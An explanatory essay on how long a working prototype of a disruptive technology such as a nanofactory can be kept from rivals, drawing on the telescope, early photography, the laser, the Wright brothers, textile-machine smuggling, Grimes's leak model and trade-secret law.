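# How long a disruptive technology can be kept secret once a working prototype exists

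## What there is to keep secret, and why the question was asked

A disruptive technology is one that can upset an industry or a balance of power. Whoever makes the first working version, however crude or costly, often has reasons to keep it secret. The maker's lead is the time until a rival has a working equivalent. Secrecy can lengthen that lead, while spies, departing employees, engineers who take finished products apart, and rivals who develop the technology independently can shorten it.

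The best-known test case in writing about future technology is an imaginary company that secretly builds the first assembler, a molecular machine that can make almost anything, including copies of itself. The company could then produce goods or weapons that no one else could match, and build more assemblers to produce them faster. The question is how long it could remain the only company with an assembler.

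### The assembler and the nanofactory

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the underlying idea in 1981 and described the assembler itself in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares it to an industrial robot shrunk to the scale of molecules. It would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and force it into place to form a chemical bond. The nearest thing in nature is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that follows instructions from a strand of RNA to join amino acids into a protein. A ribosome makes only one kind of bond, whereas an assembler could make several by changing its tool tips, and it would control the position and orientation of every piece it added. One arm that Drexler designed on paper is 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and has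 about 4 million atoms in 49 parts.

Drexler also estimated how fast such a machine could copy itself, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He put several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer at less than 150 million atoms in total, then raised the figure to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

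The nanofactory is the later version of the idea. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler explains that further study convinced him that tiny self-replicating machines were "needlessly complex and inefficient", so he proposed a factory of desktop size or larger instead. Huge numbers of molecular devices inside it would join simple chemicals into small blocks, and larger devices would join the blocks into whatever product a data file described. A 10-kilogram factory would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. The Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology* dates the end of this shift to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992 (Drexler founded the institute, a non-profit that promotes the field). Most of the public had not noticed by 2004, when Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing the point at length. According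 to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a robot arm pulled out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

Drexler gave up the idea of a free-floating, self-copying assembler, but he had little to retract about a "universal assembler". Freitas and Merkle found that phrase only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation* (1986), and Drexler wrote in the same book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". He repeated the point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), and complained that critics had attacked a stronger claim than his. Still, he did promise in the 1986 book that the machines could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, and a reader could reasonably take that to mean universal.

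In the 2015 conversation, Drexler still believed that one nanofactory could make another, probably as several pieces that fit together. If molecular parts are spaced a nanometre apart and move at 10 centimetres per second, 100 million of them pass a given device each second. Drexler divided that rate by 100 to allow for everything else a factory has to do, and still estimated that making the parts for a new metre-scale factory would take only about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

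Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the field mainly by talking to five specialists and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation that it could be done. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but its committee did not think anyone could reliably predict the speeds and error rates that real systems would reach. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive in 30 years, but none existed by 2016. In 2015 he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time.

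The specialists largely agreed that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless the jump came from a secret "Manhattan Project". They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

### From the "Leading Force" to project secrecy

Drexler himself worried about which nation would develop nanotechnology first. Anissimov's *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry* quotes an account of his reasoning from Ed Regis's 1995 book *Nano*. If someone was going to develop nanotechnology anyway, one of the democracies had better do it first, because the first nation to have it would become the world's dominant power, "the Leading Force", and could build weapons against which no other country had a defence. This is Regis's paraphrase of Drexler, so the dramatic wording may be partly Regis's.

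Regis added that the work did not call for anything like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Conceivably, someone could do it in a garage, with a personal computer for simulations and a desktop machine for making DNA. If that were right, a project would be easy to hide because few people would know about it. But many others could attempt the same work, and the owner of the first assembler would not know which of them were close behind.

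Participants in a discussion on the Foresight Institute's website worried about firms rather than nations. Paul Hughes, in *Nanotech*, imagined that the first assembler belonged to Zyvex, which in 2004 was still the only company openly pursuing assembler design as a long-term aim, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In his scenario, Zyvex might never sell the machine. It could keep the machine for its own use, or license it to large companies for $10 billion down and 20% of all their future profits. Hughes hoped competition would bring prices down. If a pound of material costs less than five cents to make, a rival can charge fifteen cents and still triple its money, so a price of ten dollars a pound would not last long. A respondent called Saige was more pessimistic, arguing that a corporation exists to gain wealth and power and would see it as wrong to let others have the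 technology at all.

Both of them were thinking mainly about patents, and a patent is close to the opposite of a secret. The holder publishes the design and relies on the courts to stop others from using it. That may work against a competitor in the same country, but it does little against a foreign government that has its own laboratory and doesn't intend to pay royalties. A company that keeps its design secret relies instead on others not knowing it, so the Relevant question is how long it takes them to find out.

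By 2014 people were also asking this about artificial intelligence. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) guided an online reading group through a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. One of the research topics Grace suggested was "How scalable is innovative project secrecy?" Scale matters because five people may be able to keep a secret that five thousand cannot. Grace credited a list by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser with inspiring some of the topics, but did not say which. A later online discussion, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, considers much the same problem for today's AI companies.

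Grace proposed eight cases to examine:

- the Manhattan Project
- Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers
- the digital currency Bitcoin
- the hacker collective Anonymous
- Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges
- three corporate development shops: Lockheed's Skunk Works, Boeing's Phantom Works and Google X

The people behind these projects were hiding very different things. The Manhattan Project's managers tried to hide the whole project, while Bitcoin's inventor published the design and the code and hid only their own identity. The lengths of time "the secret" lasted in the eight cases are therefore barely comparable.

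### Four things that can be secret

A working prototype can involve four separate secrets. The *existence secret* is the fact that someone has made the technology work. The *design secret* is the principle, drawings, recipe or code needed to make it. *Know-how*, also called tacit knowledge, is skill the makers have not written down. The fourth is the object itself, which someone can steal, capture or buy.

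Suppose a bakery makes an unusually good sourdough loaf. The loaf's existence is secret only until it goes on sale on the first morning. The recipe stays secret until the second year, when an assistant photographs the card in the kitchen before leaving for a competitor. The competitor follows the recipe but bakes flat, sour loaves for six months, because the card doesn't describe how the dough should feel when it is ready. The baker knows this but has never put it into words. The object worth stealing is the starter, the live culture of yeast and bacteria that makes the dough rise. An apprentice could have taken a spoonful in the first week and, by adding flour and water, soon grown it into a starter as good as the whole jar.

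A general-purpose nanofactory would be much more like the starter than most machines are, because it could copy itself. Someone who steals a jet engine still has to work out how to build a second one. Anissimov works through a design by Phoenix that could duplicate itself in as little as fifteen hours. If every copy also makes copies, one factory becomes 200 million in under 28 doublings, or about 18 days. He concedes that early models would probably take a good deal longer because they would need so much power and such pure raw materials.

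There are also ways to make a nanofactory less worth stealing. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a maker could build "restricted" nanofactories, which could make only a narrow range of products, and that converting one into a weapons factory would be very difficult without tools as powerful as a general-purpose nanofactory. An owner might also store the data file that describes a nanofactory outside the machine. A stolen nanofactory could not then make a copy of itself, and the owner would need to guard the file instead.

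### A rule for working out the lead

To compare cases as different as bread and bombs, it helps to have a fixed way of counting. The rule below is only bookkeeping, and nobody has established it as a research result:

> lead = the smaller of (time to independent invention) and (leak time + build time)

Time to independent invention runs from the day the first prototype works until a rival reaches the same result without the first maker's design. Leak time runs from the same day until a rival gets the design, whether through a spy, a talkative employee or the dismantling of a finished product. It is negative if the rival had the design before the prototype worked. Build time runs from when the rival gets the design until it has a working equivalent.

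Each of the four secrets affects a different part of the sum. Guarding the design delays the leak. Keeping the know-how secret lengthens the build time, as it did for the competitor with the bricks. If the object is lost, rivals usually begin to reverse-engineer it, which ends in a leaked design. But if the object can copy itself, the leak time and the build time can both shrink to almost nothing. Keeping the technology's existence secret matters mostly for independent invention, since rivals who learn that it works may start looking for it, or look harder.

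Suppose a firm gets a new kind of battery working. Its nearest rival would need another 36 months to invent an equivalent on its own, or 14 months to build one from the firm's drawings. These numbers are invented.

| What happens | Independent invention | Leak time | Build time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee sells the drawings after 10 months | 36 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Nothing ever leaks | 36 | never | 14 | 36 |
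| Nothing ever leaks, but the rival was already close | 8 | never | 14 | 8 |
| A spy had copied the drawings 6 months before the prototype worked | 36 | −6 | 14 | 8 |

In the first two rows, perfect security adds 12 months to the lead, but in the third row it adds nothing. The firm in that row keeps its secret completely and has the battery to itself for 8 months, as long as the firm in the last row, which had a spy in the building from before the start. A historian who knew only the two leads could not tell which firm had better security. Better security adds to the lead only when a stolen design would get the rival to a finished product sooner than its own research would. In this example, where independent invention takes 36 months and building from a stolen design takes 14, a theft after month 22 makes no difference.

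A scenario published by the Foresight Institute has the same structure as the third row. A Japanese government laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator and announces its results but keeps the methods quiet, which "scarcely delays the diffusion of the basic technology". A French laboratory that had already started its own project soon succeeds with an assembler that works on somewhat different principles. The Americans follow a year later, and nobody in the story steals anything. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how long real leads last, but it evidently reflects a belief that a design could stay secret and still delay rivals very little.

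The rule is a simplification. A rival may steal half the drawings and work out the rest, which combines theft with independent invention. If there are several rivals, the length of the lead depends on the fastest one, not the average. The owner can also choose to end the lead by selling the technology. Grace notes that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power, however promising that might have looked.

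Independent invention is the harder of the formula's two routes for an owner to block. Drexler thought in 2015 that governments could probably control access to existing nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but he knew of no policy at the time that would effectively stop someone from developing one independently.

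## What rivals gain from learning that it works

An announcement can help a rival even if it contains no technical detail, because it shows that the thing can be made. Until somebody succeeds, nobody knows this for sure, and a person who has tried and failed may sensibly stop. Samuel Morse, the American painter who developed an electric telegraph, once tried to capture a camera's image on paper soaked in silver nitrate, but the paper went dark where the light fell, the reverse of what he wanted. In an 1839 letter, reproduced on the website Niépce correspondance et papiers, he recalled that he "presumed the production of a true image to be impracticable" and gave up. By the time he wrote the letter, he had learned that Louis Daguerre, a painter and showman in Paris, had succeeded.

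Some invented numbers show why Morse's decision was reasonable, and why the news should have changed it. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is an even chance that a thing can be made at all and that, if it can, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working. After 20 failures, the experimenter should put the chance that it can be made at about 11%, and the chance that the next attempt will work at about 1%. If a rival then credibly reports success, the first figure jumps to nearly 100% and the second to 10%. The experimenter still has no idea how the rival did it, but another attempt is now worth about nine times as much. (This assumes that the experimenter's general approach is sound. If the rival used a completely different one, further attempts may be as hopeless as before.)

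If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the experimenter should still expect to need ten more. Those ten would take a couple of weeks if each attempt takes an afternoon, but a decade if each takes a year and a new factory.

News of a working prototype can also show rivals which approach to pursue. If a report reveals that the prototype uses lenses, rivals have good reason to stop working on mirrors. The news can also help them get funding, since a government that would not pay for a speculative project may pay to catch up with an enemy. Sometimes rivals don't need an announcement, as when Soviet physicists drew conclusions from the absence of uranium research in American journals.

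### The telescope, 1608 to 1610

*The origins of the telescope* (Van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010) traces the spread of the first telescopes almost month by month. On 25 September 1608, officials in the Dutch province of Zeeland gave Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker from Middelburg, a letter of recommendation to the national government in The Hague. Within days he was showing his instrument to Count Maurits, the commander of the Dutch army. The timing was bad for secrecy because The Hague was full of diplomats attending a peace conference with Spain, and Maurits invited the Spanish commander, Ambrogio Spinola, to look through the telescope. From a tower in the city, viewers could use it to see the clock in Delft, about 10 kilometres away, and church windows in Leiden, about 23 kilometres away.

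Lipperhey applied for a patent at the start of October. The government ordered three instruments for 900 guilders in all, on condition that he make none for anyone else. A newsletter soon carried the story abroad and described what the glasses could do in a siege. According to the translation in the University of Oxford's *The telescope*, it added that the craftsman would receive more money if he told nobody how he made them.

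Within two weeks of Lipperhey's demonstration of his telescope, two other people came forward, an unnamed young man in Middelburg and Jacob Metius of Alkmaar. Metius admitted that he had used very poor materials and that Lipperhey's instrument worked better. The Zeeland officials warned The Hague that people would try to duplicate the telescope once they knew it existed, especially after seeing the shape of the tube. In December the government refused Lipperhey a patent, though his fee was enough to buy the house next door. That same month the French ambassador found an engineer in Maurits's army who could make a copy, and told his king that imitating it was not very difficult.

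Spinola had meanwhile gone back to Brussels, where craftsmen made at least two telescopes at his request early in 1609. By April, telescopes were on sale in Paris. A Frenchman offered one to the authorities in Milan in May, and by the end of August there was one in Naples.

So many people were able to do this so quickly partly because the idea was already around. Giambattista della Porta, a well-known Neapolitan scholar, wrote in 1589 about combining a convex lens with a concave one to see distant things larger and more clearly. When he examined a telescope in August 1609, he called it a hoax and said it came from his own book. The Italian poet Raffaello Gualterotti had owned a similar device for years, but the image was so feeble that he put it aside.

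Rolf Willach found no sign that lens-makers had improved their technique in the years just before 1608, although historians have often said that lenses were getting better all over Europe and that many spectacle-makers were therefore close to a usable telescope by then. For the collection by van Helden and colleagues, he measured 57 spectacle lenses made between the early sixteenth and the mid-seventeenth century and used them as the front lenses of telescopes. Five were fairly good, four were mediocre and 48 were extremely bad. The good ones were not bunched at the end of the period, and one dated from before 1530.

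He found that the best lenses had a good centre and a badly shaped rim. When he covered the rim with a ring of cardboard, leaving an opening about a centimetre across, a blurred image became sharp. He thinks Lipperhey made this change. It would explain why nobody had built a useful telescope in the previous eighty years, and why others could build one a few weeks later. A better way of grinding lenses would have been hard to copy, but anyone who looked at the front of the tube could see the small opening.

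This is an inference, based partly on the speed of copying that it is supposed to explain, although della Porta's sketch and surviving early telescopes do show the small opening. If Willach is right, the telescope is a poor example of what rivals can gain from news alone, because anyone who handled the instrument also got the design.

Venice is a better guide to the effect of news alone, which was small there. Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian theologian and a close friend of Galileo, had the newsletter by November 1608 but did nothing with it. Stories about miraculous optical devices were common, and Italians who wanted to see distant things had put their hopes in large curved mirrors. Sarpi wrote that he would wait until he could see a telescope himself. He saw one in July 1609, when a foreigner came to Venice to sell his to the Senate. By 24 August, Galileo had presented the Senate with a better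 one, which magnified eight or nine times, and had promised the Doge to keep it a great secret, according to the University of Oxford's *The uses of the telescope, 1609-10*. The Senate gave him tenure and doubled his salary.

Galileo later insisted that he had heard only that such an instrument existed. He wrote that the news made him want to find the answer but did not make finding it any easier. He said he had reasoned by elimination that a single lens would not work and flat glass would change nothing, so the device must combine a convex lens with a concave one. Mario Biagioli, another contributor to the volume by van Helden and colleagues, doubts this account. Sarpi's letter of 21 July 1609 shows that Sarpi had examined a real telescope by then, and Biagioli thinks Galileo most likely had a detailed description of the telescope and may have seen it.

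Even Galileo's own account shows that the news helped him more than he said. He considered very few designs, and none used mirrors or three lenses. He could be confident that one of them would work only because he had heard that somebody had already made a telescope with lenses.

Galileo then built a lead of his own. By January 1610 he had a telescope that magnified 20 times, with which he discovered the moons of Jupiter. The basic design was no secret by then, but knowing how a 20-power telescope worked was not enough to make one, because the lenses were hard to grind. Galileo himself had to grind roughly 60 to 100 front lenses to get a handful good enough to show what he had found. *Replication or Monopoly* discusses the account of the historian Stillman Drake, who noted that even good astronomers had trouble confirming the discoveries because suitable telescopes were hard to come by in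 1610.

### Photography, 1839

Daguerre came much closer to revealing only that his invention worked. The news broke in Paris in January 1839, but he withheld the process until 19 August, after the French parliament had voted him a pension in exchange for it. Newhall (1990), in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*, quotes the physicist François Arago as saying that a patent would not protect the invention because anybody could use the process once Daguerre disclosed it.

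The English astronomer John Herschel heard about Daguerre from a friend's letter to Herschel's wife, dated 22 January, and was making photographs within days (Nerlich 2024). The hard part was fixing the image, which meant stopping the paper from darkening further in the light. By 30 January he had drafted a letter to William Henry Fox Talbot, an English scientist who had his own photographic process, and in it he mentioned an attempt at fixing. On 13 February he added a postscript to another letter to Talbot: "I have discovered your secret of fixing", or its equivalent.

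Herschel could do this because he already had most of the answer. In 1819 he had found that a chemical then called hyposulphite of soda dissolves silver salts, so washing a photograph with it removes the salts that light has not darkened. For twenty years he had no reason to use it that way. Daguerre had possessed his secret for at least three years, according to a contemporary account in Niépce correspondance et papiers, but Herschel needed about three weeks at most once the announcement gave him a reason to try.

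Talbot, by contrast, had already made a small negative of a window at his home in 1835, so the news did not help him invent anything, but it did make him hurry. According to Newhall, he feared that Daguerre's process was identical to his and that Daguerre would publish first. He exhibited his pictures in London on 25 January 1839 and published full directions about a month later. His method used paper instead of polished metal, so Daguerre's announcement brought a second, quite different technology into the open six months before Daguerre disclosed his own.

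Morse gained less from the news than either of them, even though he had seen Daguerre's plates. He took up photography in New York only after Daguerre's method was public. For most people, the instructions mattered far more than the news. Newhall counted 21 editions of Daguerre's instruction manual in the four months after the disclosure.

### A laser and a superconductor

The laser shows how an announcement can revive an approach that rivals have given up on. Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, made the first one from a ruby crystal in May 1960. Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, a leading researcher in the field, had argued publicly that this kind of ruby was unsuitable, and an earlier measurement had suggested it was far too inefficient. Maiman repeated the measurement and found the ruby much more efficient. Hughes held a press conference on 7 July, and other laboratories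 had ruby lasers running within weeks.

Rivals also had a press photograph of Maiman's laser. It showed a larger flash lamp than the one he had used, because the photographer thought it looked better. Some groups copied the lamp in the picture and it worked anyway, so the press conference had given away much of a workable design.

In early 1987 the physicist Paul Chu tried to announce a discovery without revealing the recipe. His group at the University of Houston and its collaborators in Alabama had found a material that lost all electrical resistance at 93 kelvin (−180°C), a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. The material contained yttrium (Y), but the manuscript Chu sent to *Physical Review Letters* had the symbol for ytterbium (Yb) instead. Rumours spread that the secret ingredient was ytterbium, apparently because someone who had seen the manuscript had talked. Chu corrected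 the symbol shortly before publication and said it was a typing error, which many of his colleagues found hard to believe.

The false formula gained Chu very little time. Researchers already knew that certain copper oxides were promising, and many were swapping one element for another and baking the mixtures in furnaces. A group in Beijing announced its own yttrium compound in late February, about four weeks after the discovery in Alabama and before Chu's paper appeared on 2 March. The decoy was also partly right, since chemists later found that the ytterbium version works at nearly the same temperature.

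### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers kept their lead for years, even though they told people what they had done. They first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and by October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour. They then stopped flying until May 1908 and refused to show buyers the machine until they signed a contract. But they wrote letters describing their flights, and their American patent, granted in 1906, explained how they twisted the wings to keep the aeroplane balanced. Much of the design was available to anyone who took their claims seriously.

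Few people believed that the Wright brothers had flown. In January 1906 a writer in *Scientific American* doubted the flights because American reporters would surely have found out about them. Many French enthusiasts were equally sceptical. This disbelief protected the Wrights from most potential rivals. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army officer, did believe the brothers and urged his government to buy a machine, but flying was so difficult that his own aeroplane did not fly until the summer of 1908.

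One measure of the Wrights' lead is the time between the first circular flights. Wilbur Wright flew a circle in September 1904, and Henry Farman flew the first officially observed one-kilometre circuit in Europe three years and four months later, in January 1908. Wilbur had not yet flown in public, so the Europeans were making progress on their own, though slowly.

European rivals sped up after Wilbur Wright began flying near Le Mans, in France, on 8 August 1908. Spectators saw smoothly banked turns that no European pilot could match. That autumn Henri Farman fitted his aeroplane with ailerons, hinged flaps that do much the same job as the Wrights' wing-twisting, and on 30 October he flew about 27 kilometres across country. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. In August, just over a year after Wilbur's first flight at Le Mans, Farman flew 180 kilometres at Reims, well past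 the 124 kilometres Wilbur had managed the previous December.

The news that controlled flight was possible explains only part of this. Builders at Le Mans could also study the machine and watch how its pilot handled it, and Farman's aeroplane at Reims had a new French engine developed independently of the Wrights.

### How much credit the news deserves

In all of these cases except the Wrights', the invention was easy for rivals to try. A spectacle-maker already had lenses, Herschel had his chemicals, and physicists in 1960 and 1987 had suitable crystals or furnaces in the building. Once they believed that success was possible, they could make several attempts in a week. Aeroplanes took months to build and could kill the pilot, so progress was slower.

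These episodes are also a biased sample, because they are famous partly for how fast the copying was. A case in which nobody else reproduced an announced result for fifteen years is less likely to be written about, or to appear in a discussion like this one. A fair test would start from a list of announcements in which the makers withheld the method, then record whether each rival reproduced the result and how long it took. The few cases here can show that news of a success sometimes helps rivals a great deal, but not how often it does.

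Some of the rivals would have succeeded without the news. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the telescope and photography. They argued that when the necessary knowledge and tools are widely available, several people tend to arrive at the same result at about the same time. Academics, for example, reinvented public-key cryptography without knowing that British government mathematicians already had it. Lists like this can overcount, because people who claim to have invented something independently may have heard more than they admit, as Galileo may well have. Still, a second claim soon after the first doesn't necessarily mean that the news made the invention possible. Talbot's process was more than three years old when he revealed it. Metius may also have had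 his telescope before Lipperhey went to The Hague, in which case the news only prompted him to apply for a patent.

News that a technology works can save a rival the time it would have spent hesitating or pursuing the wrong approach, but not the time needed to do the work. Proof that somebody had built an assembler, for example, would settle whether it can be done, but a rival without the tools for placing molecules would still have to develop them. News alone should also do little for rivals who don't believe it, as in Venice in 1608, or who lack the skill to act on it. It should help least when a rival is already convinced and working as fast as it can.

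## Staff, spies and the number of people who know

A rival who believes the news but lacks the design can often get it from somebody who has it. Some people talk too freely, as someone who had seen Chu's superconductor manuscript apparently did. Others join a competitor or start one. In 1957 eight of William Shockley's staff left his Californian transistor company and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. AI firms now sue each other over departing staff. An insider may also sell the design. Victor Lee, a scientist at the American adhesives maker Avery Dennison, passed formulas to a Taiwanese competitor for about eight years and received roughly $150,000. Some insiders publish because they think the public ought to know, as the contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013 with documents about American internet surveillance.

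A skilled person who changes sides is usually more useful to a rival than a set of drawings, because their know-how also shortens the build time.

### One apprentice's memory

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop such people from leaving. From 1718 the law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for employers abroad, and a worker who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a subject. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. It extended the ban to tools for cotton and linen in 1774, and to models and plans in 1781. Artisans could not leave freely until 1824, and the restrictions on exporting machinery lasted until 1843.

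Foreigners particularly wanted Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame, which he patented in 1769. In 1787 Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant, sent an agent to England to obtain models of Arkwright's machines, but British officials seized them. Two years later Samuel Slater, aged 21, sailed for New York with no models or drawings. He had spent more than six years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill owned by one of Arkwright's former partners, where he learned to run and maintain the machines. According to the usual account, he dressed as a farm labourer and did not tell his family he was leaving.

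The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had imitations of Arkwright's frames, but nobody could get them to spin properly. Slater judged them useless as they stood. With a local woodworker and a family of blacksmiths, he rebuilt what he could and made the rest from memory. The mill at Pawtucket was spinning by December 1790, about 15 months after he left England and 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

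The bans don't account for all 21 years. For much of that time Americans were either buying British cloth or at war with Britain, and few had money to invest in mills. But Brown's idle frames suggest that know-how was a large part of what America lacked.

### How the risk grows with numbers

By the time Slater left, Britain had well over a hundred mills of Arkwright's type and thousands of people who worked in them, of whom America needed only one. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to work out how quickly a secret becomes unsafe as more people share it. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his formula can apply to any secret.

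Suppose each insider has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one insider keeps quiet for the year is 1 − p, and the chance that all *N* of them do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a leak during the year. Grimes treats this figure as the average number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks occur independently and at random. The chance *L* of at least one leak within *t* years is then:

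> L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

where e is about 2.718.

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Grimes estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each insider went public, and solved the formula for *p*.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Snowden exposed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
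| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He deliberately overestimated the headcounts. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, although most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. Spreading one leak over more people makes each of them look more discreet, so the high counts favoured the conspiracy theories. For the same reason he used only the lowest *p* in his main results.

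For 1,000 and 100,000 insiders over five years, the formula gives these chances of a leak:

| Insiders | With the lowest p | With the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A secret with 100,000 insiders is unlikely to last long with either the lowest or the highest *p*. For 1,000 insiders, which is closer to the size of many real development projects, the expected time depends almost entirely on which scandal one takes as typical. The average wait for a leak is about 245 years with the lowest *p* and less than five years with the highest.

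### What is wrong with the formula

Readers found a mistake within days. Grimes had also considered secrets whose keepers gradually die off, and in one of his graphs the chance that such a secret had leaked rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. A reader writing as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has leaked stays leaked. Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of it, when he should have added up the changing rate year by year. In March, Grimes (2016) fixed this with new equations in *Correction*. The mistake does not affect the figures above, because they assume that the number of insiders stays constant.

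The corrected formula has another flaw. It treats the chance of a leak in a year as if it were the number of leaks, and a chance cannot exceed 1. So even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, the risk would take three years to reach 95%. In 2016 Grimes calculated that the risk would reach that level after 3.17 years if 714,000 drug-company employees were hiding a cure for cancer. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, put the figure for a somewhat larger group of drug-company staff at 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from his switch from counting in years to counting in weeks, which should not change the result. For 100,000 insiders over five years, multiplying the yearly chances of silence together gives a risk of 87%, while the formula gives 81%. For 1,000 insiders the error is too small to matter.

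The estimate of *p* is a bigger problem. Another commenter in the same thread, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could get a general value from three cases when the estimate for one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that there had been no estimates before, and three were better than none. That is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it doesn't make *p* any more certain.

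Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that Grimes counted everyone in an organisation as a conspirator, although a small group inside it might have kept the secret from the rest. If only 1,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, *p* would be about 30 times higher, and the five-year risk of a leak for a group of 1,000 would be 44% instead of 2%. Ross also calculated that, with Grimes's own *p*, a secret shared by 100 people would have only a 4% chance of leaking in a century, but it would be risky for a weapons laboratory to rely on that estimate.

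Grimes's choice of cases biases his estimate of *p* upward, because all three scandals came to light. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never did. If many groups of 30,000 have kept quiet for decades, the true *p* is lower than Grimes's cases suggest. His inflated headcounts bias his estimate downward, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

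Even a perfect version of Grimes's model would estimate only the chance that a secret becomes public, and a developer can lose its lead without that happening. A rival who steals a design usually wants to hide the theft from the owner and the design from everyone else. Victor Lee sold formulas for eight years before his employer found out, and until then the formulas would have counted as secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union without any public exposure at the time. Spies also look for recruits who know a lot and have a grievance, a debt or a cause, so one well-placed engineer may be a greater risk than a thousand clerks.

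Hagen also notes that a leak often fails to expose a conspiracy because nobody can tell a true confession from a false one. This protects a design much less, since a rival with a workshop can test it. But he also observes that many secrets need to last only until their keepers have got what they wanted. A firm that needs two years to build its factories may not care much if the design leaks in the third year.

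### When an employee leaves for a rival

Most people who take a design to a competitor do so by changing jobs, and may not think they are taking anything. American law protects a trade secret if the owner makes reasonable efforts to hide it and it is valuable because others don't know it. The owner has no claim against a rival who invents the same thing independently or works it out from the finished product. The law is also hard to apply to know-how. A New York court said in 1911 that it could not make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

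Some later courts decided that they could at least delay a departing employee's new job. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a judge may bar an employee from joining a rival if the work would inevitably involve using the old employer's secrets, even if the employee means to keep them. In the best-known case, William Redmond, a manager at PepsiCo, accepted a job in 1994 at Quaker, which owned the sports drink Gatorade. He had no non-compete agreement with PepsiCo, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. A federal court in Illinois still kept him out of the new job for about five months, until May 1995.

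Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay's *Trade secrets and innovation* (2018) used such rulings to study what happens when the law makes it harder for inventors to leave their employers. State courts adopted the doctrine at different times and some rejected it, so the researchers could compare inventors before and after a ruling with inventors in unaffected states over the same years. The study covered 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003. The researchers counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

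After a state adopted the doctrine, its inventors' output by this measure fell by 4–6% over the next two to four years. When the researchers compared Illinois only with seven other Midwestern states, the drop was about 7%. By the fifth year they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, partly because fewer inventors remained in the data. They also report a drop of around 25% for whole states, but that figure is not very reliable, because they report a similar drop in states whose courts rejected the doctrine.

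Fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions, because a firm that can hold on to its staff has less reason to patent and more reason to keep its inventions secret. Ganglmair and Reimers (2021), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger trade-secret protection disproportionately reduced patenting of manufacturing processes, which outsiders would not otherwise see. To get around this ambiguity, Contigiani and colleagues looked separately at industries such as chemicals, where a product may depend on a single patent and firms are reluctant to go without one. Patent quality, judged by citations, fell by about 5% in those industries but hardly changed in industries such as electronics, where a product may contain many patented parts.

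The researchers think inventors made less effort because a good record did less to help them get a better job elsewhere. Their evidence is indirect. In industries with few patents per product, inventors affected by the doctrine moved towards inventions with uses in more fields, as they might if they hoped to impress employers who were not direct competitors. If the main damage came from people and ideas circulating less, one would expect inventors to combine ideas in less original ways, but the researchers found no sign of this.

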